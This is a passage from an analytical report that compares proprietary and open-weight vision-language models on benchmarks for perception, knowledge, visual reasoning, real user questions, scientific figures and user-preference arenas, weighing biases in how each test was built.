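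The captions contain only details that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Seed-1.8 identified, so an open-weight model gets no credit for identifying something all three missed. If all three misread a small label and the annotator overlooks the mistake, a model that reads it correctly could lose points. Discarding images on which the three disagreed probably helps later versions of them too, since it removes images that were hard for GPT, Gemini or Seed but keeps those that would be hard only for Qwen or Kimi.

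The choice of checks could add to this advantage. Gemini 3 Pro selected the facts counted as essential, and newer Gemini models may well tend to mention the same facts. The easy-wrong checks target mistakes made by the models in the pool, so if most of those models were open-weight, the checks would target mistakes typical of open-weight models.

Human verification deals with only part of the problem. The annotators corrected errors, such as a caption that treated the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork, and another that put a pig outside its pen when it was standing in the doorway. They also deleted claims they could not confirm about blurred areas. But they could not restore the discarded images, and omissions are easy to overlook when editing fluent drafts hundreds of words long. The paper describes this verification step as "lightweight" in one place and "meticulous" in another.

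Helping to write the captions does not seem to have guaranteed a high score. Seed-1.8, one of the three models that wrote them, scored 54.3%, well below Qwen3.5. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also scored below Qwen3.5, even though GPT-5.2 had helped write the captions. An unfair advantage is harder to rule out for Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro helped write the captions, wrote the checks and then scored 68.8%, and two newer Gemini models ranked second and third.

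The comparison with human judgments supports the broad ranking in PerceptionRubrics, but it cannot show whether the lead of Seed and Gemini over Qwen3.5 is 8 points or 4. On Vision Arena, people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. PerceptionRubrics ranked five models in the same order as those votes, and the scores had a correlation of 0.92. Two older captioning tests agreed with the votes much less closely. But the five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B. They included no Gemini or Seed model, and none of the models behind the 8.5-point gap. A random ordering of five models would also match the votes one time in 120.

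The three rescored models ranked in the same order under both judges, although GPT-5.5 gave scores about 6 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B did. Both judges used the same checks, so this comparison can't reveal bias in the checks themselves. A more direct test would rebuild the captions and checks with Qwen3.5 on the panel and measure how much the gap shrinks.

The way the test was made may explain some of the 8.5 points, but probably not all of them. StepFun had no obvious motive to make open-weight models look bad, and WorldBench used human-written questions and found a similar weakness on documents.

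### Knowing: names for rare things

A model can make out a bird clearly and still lack the knowledge to name it. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of knowledge with 3,500 questions, mostly about the names of things in pictures, such as a bird called the chestnut shortwing, the EgyptAir logo and the video-game character Bayle the Dread. Answers have to be specific, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise (The Decoder, *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*).

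The researchers left out questions that require reading text, arithmetic or several steps of reasoning, and chose pictures without labels or watermarks. They used five models to sort the questions by difficulty, removed those that all five got right, and kept only some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the final set, none of the five gave a correct answer. Human reviewers went over those questions a second time to check that they were hard because they required rare knowledge, not because the picture was unclear. Harder questions tended to be about things whose names appear less often in a large vocabulary drawn from image captions.

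| Model | Class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | proprietary | 47.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | proprietary | 36.8 |
| Seed-1.5-vision-pro | proprietary | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open-weight | 23.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | open-weight | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | open-weight | 17.7 |

The gap between the two leaders is 1.1 points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5. Without Kimi K2.5, the gap would be 23.9 points. The conclusion about knowledge therefore depends almost entirely on one open-weight model, whose maker, Moonshot AI, also made the test.

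As a precaution, Moonshot removed pictures that closely matched ones in two large public collections and replaced some of them with video stills. But it took the first list of subjects from its internal lexicons and extended it with the help of Kimi and GPT. If Moonshot used the same lexicons to choose Kimi's training data, the model would have an advantage that a search for duplicate pictures could not detect. The 36% of questions about specifically Chinese subjects might also help a Chinese model, though Qwen and GLM are also Chinese and scored much lower.

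Another explanation is size, since models store facts in their parameters and Kimi K2.5 has over four times as many as Qwen3-VL-235B. Within each family, the larger model did better. Qwen3-VL-235B beat the 32-billion-parameter version by 5.8 points, and GLM-4.6V beat its smaller Flash version by 4.2. Training data matters too. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a few prominent things appear in it often and with good descriptions, while most things are rare. Alibaba adjusted its sampling to compensate, but Qwen3-VL still knew only half as many of the answers as Gemini 3 Pro.

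Zhou and colleagues excluded one category, identifying public figures, from these totals because proprietary models so often refused to answer. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 50.9 on those questions, measured by an F-score that combines accuracy with the share of questions attempted. It may therefore be more useful for naming people in a news archive, even if the proprietary models know who they are.

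### When a failure to know is a failure to see

WorldVQA cannot fully separate knowledge from sight, because a model may have learned a name but miss the visual detail needed to identify the subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in four models with 9 to 30 billion parameters, using 1,257 questions about facts connected with something in a picture, such as when a certain tower was built. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. When given the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, which shows that they had usually learned the fact but had not recognised the subject.

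In a second experiment, the researchers used pictures whose subject a model identified in only some of eight attempts. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning of a failed attempt, just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the sentence described the picture in general terms and by 13.3 points when it gave a distinctive detail. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys suggests that one of them is Saint Peter.

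The size of that effect depends partly on how Min and colleagues chose the details. They kept only those that let another model, GPT-6 Luna, name the subject without seeing the picture. Even so, the models had named the subject correctly in other attempts, so they already had the necessary knowledge. Some of the errors on WorldVQA are therefore likely errors of seeing. The study did not include the large proprietary models, so it does not show whether they are better at noticing such details.

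### Reasoning: puzzles that need a picture

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a test of 1,505 questions from websites and Chinese civil-service exams. Its ten categories range from counting patterns and locating photographs to Sudoku and logical deduction. The researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted questions that a model could not answer from a written description of the picture. To check, they replaced the pictures with captions and retested Qwen3-VL-32B. Its score fell by 48% on VisReason, but by less than 7% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista, three widely used tests of visual reasoning.

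On VisReason, Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.5%, 20.8 points higher than the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which scored 26.7%. Ten graduate students averaged 71.4%, but each worked on the kinds of question that suited them, so an average person would probably score lower.

| Category | People (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) | Gap between the models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
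| Combining clues | 74.8 | 68.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| Finding an object and marking its position | 81.7 | 44.2 | 7.1 | 37.1 |
| Counting patterns | 66.9 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| Working out where a photograph was taken | 80.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Sudoku | 45.6 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| Board games | 56.9 | 51.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
| Deduction | 78.1 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 8.5 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 71.6 | 43.9 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
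| Induction | 80.6 | 53.1 | 46.2 | 6.9 |
| Spotting differences | 77.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The gap is widest on questions that require looking closely or, when the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, knowledge of the world. It is much narrower on deduction and induction, the tasks closest to pure reasoning. The gap is also small on spotting differences, but that means little because both models failed almost completely. This pattern fits the idea that open-weight models reason nearly as well as proprietary ones once they have the facts from the picture.

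The question format may exaggerate that pattern, though. Across the whole test, Gemini 3 Pro led by only 7.0 points on multiple-choice questions but by 28.8 on open-ended ones. Several weak models scored about 20% on deduction and induction, which looks like guessing among a few options. If those questions had four options each, correcting for guessing would widen the two gaps to about 11 and 9 points, still far less than 30.

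The Sudoku results are stronger evidence against the idea that proprietary and open-weight models reason almost equally well. Three models, including a smaller Qwen3-VL, solved all ten puzzles in an easy set with the same format, so they evidently knew the rules and could read the grid. On the main set, Qwen3-VL-235B solved 4.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 30.0% and GPT-5.2 38.2%, a difference that seems to come from reasoning. But a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters solved 9.2%, so the larger model's 4.0% may reflect something other than its ability, such as running out of tokens before finishing an answer.

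The test settings may also have lowered the proprietary models' scores. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro and the full-size GPT-5 models at low reasoning effort to save money. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1% at low effort and 33.2% at high effort.

A gap also appears on formal science problems, which are much further from everyday use. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 Olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with the evidence for each spread over about three images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.5%, about 15 points more than the best open-weight model. Scores rose when the researchers pasted all the images for a problem into a single picture, which suggests that models have trouble connecting separate images, in addition to any trouble with reasoning.

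### Has reasoning caught up?

The gaps on VisReason and OMIBench conflict with the claim in PerceptionRubrics (Wei and colleagues) that open-weight models often rival proprietary ones in reasoning. The paper did not test this part of its claim. It instead cites the developers' own technical reports on two open-weight model families, Qwen3-VL and StepFun's Step3-VL.

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. VisReason appeared in May 2026, but the best open-weight model it tested dates from 2025. PerceptionRubrics includes the newer Qwen3.5. All three main tests include Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, so their scores allow a fairer comparison.

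| Test | Main ability | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) | Gap (points) | Qwen errors per Gemini error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionRubrics | seeing | 68.8 | 41.9 | 26.9 | 1.9 |
| WorldVQA | knowing | 47.4 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 1.5 |
| VisReason | reasoning | 47.5 | 26.7 | 20.8 | 1.4 |

The comparison is imperfect because WorldVQA used the version of Qwen3-VL without extended reasoning and the strict gate in PerceptionRubrics exaggerates differences. Still, the gap is large on all three tests. It is somewhat wider for seeing than for reasoning, which agrees with the direction of the claim, but open-weight models are still far behind on reasoning.

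Newer open-weight models may have changed this. On PerceptionRubrics, Qwen3-VL-235B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 26.9 points, but the newer Qwen3.5-397B trails it by 7.2. VisReason has no score for Qwen3.5. A similar improvement there would close most of the gap, but a model that describes images better does not necessarily reason better about them.

Age cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL is among the models the paper cites as evidence of near-parity in reasoning, yet it trails by 21 points on VisReason. The kind of task must matter too. On MMMU and MathVista, which are typical tests of visual reasoning, a model can do almost as well with a caption as with the picture, and the rest of the task is largely reasoning in words. VisReason was designed to prevent a caption from replacing the picture, so a model that misses a detail has nothing correct to reason from.

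The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that open-weight models are close to proprietary ones on reasoning problems that can be put into words, and further behind when the reasoning depends on looking closely at the image. The WorldBench results, which come from newer models, also support this, since the gap is far smaller on academic pictures than on documents. The exceptions are Sudoku, where the older Qwen3-VL trailed badly even though the pictures are simple, and OMIBench, where it is unclear how much of the 15-point gap comes from the images.

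Results for a still newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, suggest that knowledge may now be the larger weakness, at least against some proprietary models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares it with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two older proprietary models. The best proprietary score is 1.2 points above Kimi K3's on a perception test and 1.5 points above it on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. On a version of WorldVQA, Claude Fable 5 leads by 5.7 points. But Moonshot made both the perception test and WorldVQA, and the comparison leaves out Gemini models, which took three of the top four places on PerceptionRubrics.

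## Does the gap hold for real users and professional work?

Researchers wrote most of the questions in the tests described so far and tried to make each one clear. People with a problem to solve are less careful, and they post a photo, ask "what is this?" and expect the reader to work out the rest. On 653 questions asked by Korean internet users, the best proprietary model led the best open-weight model by about 10 points, slightly more than on WorldBench. The lead was 16 points on figures from scientific papers and under 4 on photographs from seven fields, such as wildlife and driving. When users vote on answers to their own questions without knowing which models wrote them, they also slightly favour the best proprietary models.

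### Questions from Korean forums

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, started from 86,052 questions with pictures on nine Korean websites, including a general question-and-answer service, a gaming community and forums for programmers and biologists. One user asked for the name of a worm-like creature seen in the sea off Jeju Island, which turned out to be a snail. Another asked where to buy skirting board to replace a piece their dog had torn off.

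Only 653 questions, or 0.76%, made it into the test. GPT-4o screened out questions that were offensive, subjective or likely to date quickly. The researchers then dropped every question that three older proprietary models answered well on average, which removed 88% of what was left. They also dropped questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer about as well without the picture, and seven Korean speakers checked the rest. The questions are real but not typical, because most of the easy ones were removed.

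A language model turned each forum answer into a checklist of one to five items for scoring the responses. For a photo of a small device behind a steering wheel, one item is identifying it as a driver-monitoring camera, and another is explaining that it watches for drowsiness and distraction. GPT-5 Mini scored each response 1, 0.5 or 0 on every item, and the average was the score for the question.

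Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 45 models, at 48.5%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 48.0%. The best open-weight model was Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 38.4% according to the appendix of Choi and colleagues' paper. The gap between the best models is therefore 10.1 points, with a margin of error of at most about 5 points. Qwen3-VL-235B also beat Grok 4 (36.1%) and two of the smaller GPT and Gemini models. Choi and colleagues nevertheless name Skywork-R1V3-38B, at 27.8%, as the strongest open-weight model, which would make the gap 20.8 points, and conclude that open-weight models reach roughly half the accuracy of the best proprietary ones. Their appendix lists even a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters slightly higher than Skywork, at 28.0%.

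The appendix also gives scores by field. The table below compares the best GPT, Gemini or Grok model in each field with the best open-weight model.

| Field | Questions | Best proprietary (%) | Best open-weight (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and IT | 75 | 60.0 | 37.8 | 22.2 |
| Entertainment and arts | 50 | 44.4 | 22.8 | 21.6 |
| Transport | 35 | 57.7 | 37.4 | 20.3 |
| Coding | 45 | 57.0 | 40.1 | 16.9 |
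| Animals, plants and other natural objects | 92 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 16.0 |
| Shopping | 27 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 12.6 |
| Daily life | 51 | 51.3 | 39.1 | 12.2 |
| Business and economics | 37 | 58.4 | 47.3 | 11.1 |
| Health | 21 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 6.2 |
| Science | 81 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 26 | 60.9 | 68.7 | −7.8 |

The individual rows are uncertain because the margin of error could be as much as 16 points for IT and 26 for mathematics, so the open-weight lead in mathematics may be luck. That lead also comes from a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which happened to do best of the many Qwen versions tested. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 54.3% in mathematics, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

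In science, GPT-5 scored 36.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.9%, far below GPT-5 Mini's 52.5%. It is surprising that GPT-5 trailed its smaller version by 16 points. Each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, and the larger models may have used these up on reasoning before finishing their answers. If so, the near-tie in science reflects the limit more than the models' abilities.

Still, the order of the fields makes sense. A typical mathematics question shows a folded shape and asks for an angle, so the picture contains everything the model needs. In coding, one user asked why the editor had underlined an ordinary definition in red. The likely cause was Korean characters in the project folder's name. A model can read that screenshot correctly and still not know the cause unless it has seen the problem before.

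Almost a quarter of the questions depend on knowledge of Korea. When shown orange bags beside a country road, models suggested safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers would know them as sandbags for snowy weather. VARCO-VISION-2.0, a 14-billion-parameter Korean model built for Korean users, scored 15.6% overall, about the same as the general-purpose InternVL3.5 model of that size (16.0%).

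### Does a clearer question help?

The researchers also tested how much of the difficulty came from vague wording. GPT-5.1, with web search, rewrote each question to include what the asker had left out, and three people checked every rewrite. For example, a gamer had asked, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewritten question names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task.

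The researchers retested six models, and all six improved, by between 7.8 and 21.7 points. The scores for four of them were as follows.

| Model | Original question (%) | Rewritten question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 |

The experiment tested six proprietary models, so it cannot show whether clearer wording changes the gap with open-weight models. But clearer wording can help a weak model much more than a strong one. It cut GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Nano from 26.8 points to 14.6. If Qwen3-VL-235B gained as little as the least improved of the six, it would reach about 46%, and the gap would be 11 points. If it gained as much as GPT-5 Nano, it would reach 60% and take the lead. The true figure probably lies within this wide range.

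The rewriting also did more than make the questions clearer. GPT-5.1's instructions required each new question to make sense to someone who could not see the picture, so the question often had to identify the subject. A model that is told the name of a game, for example, no longer has to recognise it. Min and colleagues found that models often know a fact but fail to recognise what the picture shows, so some of the improvement must come from this help with recognition.

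Web search also raised GPT-5's score on the original questions, from 48.0% to 55.6%, which is more than half the gain from rewriting them. Companies can connect open-weight models to a search engine too, which might recover some of the accuracy lost in fields such as IT and entertainment. But the vague questions often contain no useful search terms, and a model that cannot identify what an image shows will struggle to supply them.

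A small follow-up in English suggests the size of such effects depends on the language. On 100 English questions from the Stack Exchange forums, rewriting raised four proprietary models' scores by only 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 Nano scored 44.4% on the original English questions, more than double its score in Korean. After rewriting, missing cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0% of the errors in Korean and 2.7% in English. The Korean and English questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but the 10-point gap may well be smaller for English speakers.

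### Which answers do users prefer?

Unlike forum questions, most questions people ask a model have no reference answer. A preference arena relies on the user's judgment instead. The user uploads a picture and asks about it, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap et al., 2024) provides 230,000 conversations from one such site, Chatbot Arena, with 73,000 users writing in 138 languages. About 30,000 of these conversations compare two models and include the user's vote.

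The site fits a statistical model to all the votes and gives each AI system a score. Only differences between scores have a meaning. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

Arena (2026) used 694,202 user votes to rank 102 vision-language models on 13 March 2026. A Google model came first with 1288 points (±8), and the best open-weight model, from Moonshot, came tenth with 1245 (±10). CodeSOTA, a site that collects test results, identifies the two as Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The 43-point difference means users would prefer the Google model in about 56% of comparisons that don't end in a tie, or between 54% and 58% allowing for the margins of error.

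Open-weight models took four of the top 20 places. As on WorldBench, proprietary models' results varied widely by developer. Anthropic's best entry came 26th, behind six open-weight models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and xAI's best came 38th. The margins of error overlap for several of these models, but the rankings show no sign that users prefer proprietary models as a group.

The gap was once much larger. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published the first vision ranking in June 2024. GPT-4o scored 1226, and the best open-weight model, LLaVA 1.6 34B, scored 1014. This 212-point gap implies that GPT-4o would beat LLaVA 77% of the time.

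Open-weight models do not seem to be at a greater disadvantage in these votes when questions include pictures. Stanford HAI's *technical performance* reports that the top proprietary model had 1,503 points on Arena's general ranking in March 2026 and the top open-weight model had 1,454. This 49-point difference corresponds to a 57% win rate for the proprietary model, almost the same as for vision. Stanford HAI describes the difference as 3.3%, but a percentage is misleading here because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the percentage by about 40% without changing any predicted win rate.

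The March ranking also predates the strongest current models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash joined the vision ranking in August, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Because GPT-6 Astra pulled so far ahead on Humanity's Sixth Sense, users may now prefer the leading proprietary model by more than 56 to 44. But few people ask questions that hard, so users may barely notice the difference.

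### Why preference is not accuracy

A vote can reflect accuracy only when one answer is better in substance and the user can tell. In the invented 200-question example from the first section, only the proprietary model was right on 28 questions, only the open-weight model was right on 14, and the two were both right or both wrong on the other 158. If users always recognise a correct answer and split their votes evenly on those 158, the proprietary model wins 28 + 79 = 107 contests, or 53.5%, which would put it about 24 points ahead on Arena's scale.

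Now suppose the open-weight model writes more appealingly and wins 60% of those 158 contests. It gets 14 + 95 = 109 votes and comes out ahead, though it is still 7 points less accurate. A modest preference for its tone or layout is enough to reverse the order because it affects many more questions than the difference in accuracy does. Chou and colleagues found that response style does influence votes.

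Users also cannot always recognise a correct answer. Someone who asks for the name of a mushroom usually doesn't know it, and may well prefer a wrong name if it is given more confidently than the right one.

Other influences on votes have nothing to do with what the answers say. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests between models partway through. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. It can do this because it knows each answer's position and each model's developer, but there is no similar record of which answers were true.

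Arena and WorldBench rank two open-weight models differently. Kimi K2.5 scores 18 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B on Arena, but its accuracy on WorldBench is 4.1 percentage points lower. The Arena difference is just within the margin of error, so the reversal is not certain. Even so, the WorldBench result is more relevant to a buyer who cares about correct answers.

### Figures from scientific papers

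Scientists often need to read a value or a trend off somebody else's graph. *VeriSciQA* tests this with multiple-choice questions about figures from research papers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote the questions from the text of each paper instead of from the figure, because models often misread figures.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, processes the paragraphs that refer to a figure and extracts claims about what the figure shows. It turns each usable claim into a question with a correct answer. GPT-4o is then given the figure and writes three plausible wrong answers. For example, one question is which Indian state had the most queries about pests relative to its farmland.

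Each question must then pass three checks:

- DeepSeek-V3 must be able to find the answer in the paper's text.
- Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor OpenAI's o4-mini may find it from the caption alone.
- With the figure and caption, o4-mini must choose the expected answer in at least two of three attempts.

Of 261,116 questions, 20,272 passed. The researchers tested six models on a random 2,000 of them, giving each model the figure, its caption and the four options.

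| Model | Class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 80.5 |
| o3 | proprietary | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | proprietary | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open-weight | 64.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | open-weight | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 54.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash leads the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B by 15.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Qwen makes 1.8 times as many mistakes, and correcting for guessing widens the gap to about 21 points. This difference is serious for anyone collecting data from published graphs, although even Gemini 3 Flash's answers would need checking, since its accuracy is 80.5%.

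GPT-5.2 came last, 10 points behind the Qwen model and 24 behind o3, an older OpenAI model. Because GPT-5.2 is newer than o3, a test setting seems a likelier cause than a lack of ability. Settings differed between models, and GPT-5.2 may have run with little or no extended reasoning. Excluding GPT-5.2, every proprietary model in the test scored at least 10 points higher than every open-weight one.

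Like the discarding of images in PerceptionRubrics, the last of the three checks might have favoured proprietary models, especially OpenAI's, because it removed questions that o4-mini tended to get wrong. Li and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Flash, from another company, still beat o4-mini. The check is therefore unlikely to have given o4-mini a large advantage. The result is weaker evidence that the check didn't disadvantage Qwen, because the two proprietary models could be good at the same kinds of figure.

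The gap varies considerably by subject. In physics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 63%. In mathematics, they scored 81% and 77%. If the sample has the same mix of subjects as the full set, the margins of error are about 9 points for physics and 7 for mathematics, so the gap probably is larger in physics. Li and colleagues write that open-weight models did worst in physics and mathematics, but that fits only InternVL3.5, which scored 49% in mathematics. Mathematics was Qwen3-VL-235B's best subject.

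The gaps were widest on box plots, line plots and heatmaps. Among question types, they were widest for comparisons and relationships, such as whether one quantity rises as another falls. These questions usually require the model to follow a particular line, match its colour to the legend and read its height against the axis, and a mistake at any step leads to a wrong answer.

### What does extra training add?

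Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples from one field. Some proprietary developers sell a similar service, but with an open-weight model the user keeps both the data and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning might therefore let a laboratory or company make up for an open-weight model's lower initial accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on their questions and then tested it on four sets of scientific questions from other sources.

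| Test | Before training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, describing charts | 66.0 | +3.3 |
| CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 42.4 | +2.1 |
| MMStar, science and technology | 48.0 | +2.0 |
| MathVista, scientific reasoning | 67.2 | +0.8 |

Training on all 20,272 questions gave an average gain of 2.05 points. On MathVista, the improvement amounts to one more correct answer out of 122. Training on just 500 questions gave an average gain of 1.05 points, so using about forty times as much data added only one point and closes the gap slowly.

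The quality of the training data mattered more than the amount. Training on the same number of questions from SPIQA, an earlier collection, lowered the average by 0.4 points. Training on questions that had skipped all the researchers' checks lowered it by the same amount. Training on ArXivQA, another earlier collection, improved chart description by 5.4 points but made reasoning worse. Li and colleagues had found that 37 of a sample of 100 ArXivQA questions were faulty.

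Fine-tuning may help more in fields with unusual images, because charts are common on the web and a general model has already seen many of them. But the fine-tuned model still got more than half of the chart-reasoning questions wrong. This evidence suggests that moving to a bigger or newer open-weight model would help a scientist far more than fine-tuning a small one.

### Photographs from seven fields

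The gap was much smaller in a study of ordinary photographs. In *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 1,704 photographs of wildlife, other animals, people, vehicles, food, kitchens and streets seen from a car. They wanted specialists to be able to test models on their own kind of image with few resources.

The method starts from photographs in which somebody has already outlined each object. Software uses the outlines to count objects or check whether two of them touch, and a second program estimates how far away everything is. People add a few details, such as whether one object partly hides another. Fixed rules, without a language model, then turn this information into 25 kinds of question. The extra human labelling cost about $27 per field. The method produced 37,171 questions, or about 22 per photograph, and human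 volunteers and raters scored 93.7% on them.

| Field | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Qwen2-72B (%) | Llama 3.2 90B (%) | Best-against-best gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.8 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 6.2 |
| Food | 70.0 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 3.8 |
| Vehicles | 71.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 3.5 |
| Street scenes | 78.0 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife | 74.6 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 3.3 |
| Kitchens | 66.6 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 1.9 |
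| Other animals | 75.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 0.4 |
| All fields | 72.4 | 68.8 | 65.9 | 3.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is proprietary, came first in every field. The open-weight Qwen2-72B scored 68.8% overall, 1.0 point behind GPT-4o (69.8%) and 0.2 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69.0%). It beat GPT-4o by 0.3 points on kitchens and by 3.6 points on animals, where it was about as good as any proprietary model available at the time.

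All of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't directly measure the performance of current ones. Rädsch and colleagues also chose fields that are common in public image collections, so the models' training data may include many similar pictures. The questions are also rather artificial. Few people need to know which of two marked objects is closer to the camera, and the hardest task was completing a jigsaw puzzle. But the method has no obvious bias towards proprietary or open-weight models, because no model was used to write or select the questions.

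### What makes the gap wide in some fields?

One difference is how much knowledge the questions require beyond what the picture shows. The Korean gaps are about 20 points or more in IT, entertainment and transport, where the answer may depend on a particular program, actor or car. They are small or absent in mathematics and science. Across the seven fields that Rädsch and colleagues studied, where a person can answer without special knowledge, the overall gap is 3.6 points.

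Missing knowledge cannot explain the 15.9-point gap on scientific figures, though, because the models get the caption and the checks were meant to remove any question that needed more than the figure and caption. The difficulty here seems to be reading a crowded graphic exactly, the same weakness that appeared on documents and charts in WorldBench. Misjudging a position by a few pixels can change the answer on a line plot, but it rarely does in a detailed photograph, such as one of a kitchen.

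The Korean test and *VeriSciQA* both included Qwen3-VL-235B but compared it with different models. In both, it came close to the leading proprietary models in mathematics and was well behind them in fields that require specific knowledge or precise reading. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of which models each team chose.

The gap on photographs may look small only because it was measured earlier. Rädsch and colleagues tested models from 2024, while the other two teams tested models from 2025, and proprietary models could have pulled ahead on every kind of image in between. In Arena's votes, open-weight models were much closer to the top in March 2026 than in June 2024, which is evidence against this explanation, but those votes mix all kinds of questions.

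The Korean test has only 21 health questions, all from public forums. With so few questions, the measured 6-point gap could easily reflect a true gap of zero or 20 points. Answering a question about a rash or a supplement label is also very different from reading an X-ray.

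## How much depends on which model version is tested?

On HumanSightBench, a November 2026 test of visual questions that people find easy, two OpenAI models scored 28.4 points apart. That gap is larger than the 19.4 points by which the best proprietary model led the best open-weight model. If the weaker OpenAI model had been the only proprietary model tested, the best open-weight model would have led by 9 points.

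### Sixteen gaps from one test

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short-answer questions that require a careful look at a picture but no special knowledge. One asks how many eggs three trays can hold, and another asks which way a small fox is looking. A third asks for the text in a jagged speech bubble, which contains the meaningless word "cirto". Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt.

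Three adults, working separately with 60 seconds each, had to answer a question correctly before it could go into the test. Some questions still look rather hard to answer in that time, such as one with 106 rings of the same colour to count. The researchers then removed questions that models answered too well.

Eight models, four proprietary and four open-weight, had three attempts at each question. A model was counted as solving a question if at least one of its attempts was right. Pairing each proprietary model with each open-weight model gives 16 possible accuracy gaps.

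| Proprietary model | Gap with GLM-5.3-Flash (46.2%) | Gap with Kimi K2.6 (42.2%) | Gap with Qwen3-VL-235B (32.4%) | Gap with GLM-4.6V (24.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (65.6%) | 19.4 | 23.4 | 33.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (63.9%) | 17.7 | 21.7 | 31.5 | 39.9 |
| Seed-Evolving (58.4%) | 12.2 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (37.2%) | −9.0 | −5.0 | 4.8 | 13.2 |

The margin of error on each gap is about 2.5 points, so luck in the choice of questions explains very little of this range.

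The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, is 19.4 points. Su and colleagues report 23.4 points because they class GLM-5.3-Flash as proprietary and so treat Kimi K2.6 as the best open-weight model. GLM-5.3-Flash is open-weight, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

Su and colleagues were right to class Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary, because its released weights are text-only. When Alibaba (2026) launched the model on 3 August, it promised to release the weights, so the model could be mistaken for an open-weight one. Classing it as open-weight would have shrunk the gap to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

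### How much of the gap is age?

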